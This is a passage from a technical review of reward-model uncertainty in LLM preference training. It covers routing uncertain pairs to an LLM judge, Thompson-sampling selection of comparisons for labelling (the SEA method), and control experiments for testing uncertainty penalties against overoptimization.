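| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench: uncertain pairs | RewardBench: random pairs | RM-Bench: uncertain pairs | RM-Bench: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
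| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty is more accurate than choosing at random, at every share of pairs sent. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests they were harder, but choosing by uncertainty is still more accurate for the same judging time. On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs chosen by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42% chosen at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

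The benefit was smaller in the trained policy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when the judge compared about 18% of pairs chosen at random, and 29.8% when the judge compared a similar share chosen by uncertainty. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, random choice did slightly better at one of the three thresholds. Comparing even 18% of pairs took more than 21,000 calls to the judge.

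These two methods used 8B backbones, so a developer with a 0.6B or 1.7B reward model has to test them again at that size. A smaller model makes more mistakes for the judge to correct, but its uncertainty estimate may also be worse at finding them.

### Choosing comparisons to label

Uncertainty about a response can be a reason to label it rather than avoid it, because the reward model may learn more from that label.

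| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Three common rules would each send a different pair to the annotator:

- **Uncertainty sampling** chooses the pair whose predicted probability is closest to one half. That is A and B, with a probability of 0.52. But all three heads already agree that this pair is nearly a tie, so the label would probably teach them little.
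- **Choice by ensemble variance** picks the pair on which the heads' probabilities differ most. That is C and D, where the heads give C a 95%, 35% and 57% chance of winning. The label would be informative, but no head considers D the best response.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it has a different favourite. Head 1 prefers C and the others prefer A, so the annotator compares A and C. This label helps to settle which response is best.

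*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations for using these rules. When a deployed system asks its users to compare two answers, both should be good, which favors Thompson sampling. When paid annotators compare the answers, bad ones do no harm if the labels are useful. Even then, the researchers found that always choosing the most uncertain pair was not the best strategy.

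The SEA method combines Thompson sampling with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, with language models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and a simulated annotator, SEA needed fewer labels to reach a given win rate than two other active methods or training on ordinary samples from the current policy. It also gave higher final win rates with all three preference-training algorithms tested.

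Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues also used two Thompson draws for each prompt in earlier work, estimating uncertainty with small heads on a pretrained model. Their reward model learned from each new batch of labels, but their policy stayed fixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed policy may never generate the responses most useful to compare.

#### Why these results differ from the earlier null result

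Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from active learning in 2022. One of their selection rules, like SEA's, followed a randomly chosen ensemble member, so the choice of rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their results and SEA's. They selected from existing pairs of summaries, whereas SEA chooses among new responses and can pair any two of them. SEA also updates the policy as labels arrive, so later labels are for better responses.

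The two studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving measured the reward model's performance on a fixed test set, while SEA's main result is the policy's win rate. A label that shows which of two excellent responses is better may improve the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

New responses alone don't guarantee a benefit, since Melikidze and colleagues also used them and found the most uncertain pairs hardly better than random ones. None of these studies varied new responses, policy updates and the selection rule one at a time, so it's unclear how much each matters.

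### Checking that the uncertainty estimate helps

Any penalty that makes the reward less predictable weakens optimization, which can reduce overoptimization even if the uncertainty estimate u contains no information. To test for this, a developer can shuffle the values of u among the responses to each prompt and train a second policy with the same penalty weight λ. The penalties then have the same sizes but no longer match the responses. If the second policy does as well as the first, the estimate isn't helping. An ensemble also needs a control policy trained on the plain mean of its rewards, which has the benefit of averaging but no penalty.

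People, or at least a model that had no part in the training, should judge these comparisons. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so this test can detect a difference as large as the 7 to 8 points Coste and colleagues found in PPO, but not one of 2 points.

A fair test of an ensemble also compares it with a single larger model that needs about as much computation. For five separate 0.6B reward models, the closest Qwen3 alternative is the 4B model. If both options train equally good policies, the larger model is usually the better choice because it is also more accurate on ordinary pairs.

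A tighter KL limit can remove much of an ensemble's apparent advantage, and it adds no computation when scoring responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.025, the policy that Eisenstein and colleagues trained against a single 220M reward model scored −0.35, while the policy trained against the average of five differently pretrained models scored 1.22. When each policy used its best coefficient, the scores were 1.43 and 1.75, so the ensemble's lead fell from 1.57 to 0.32. A developer should therefore tune the KL coefficient separately for the policies with and without the uncertainty estimate.
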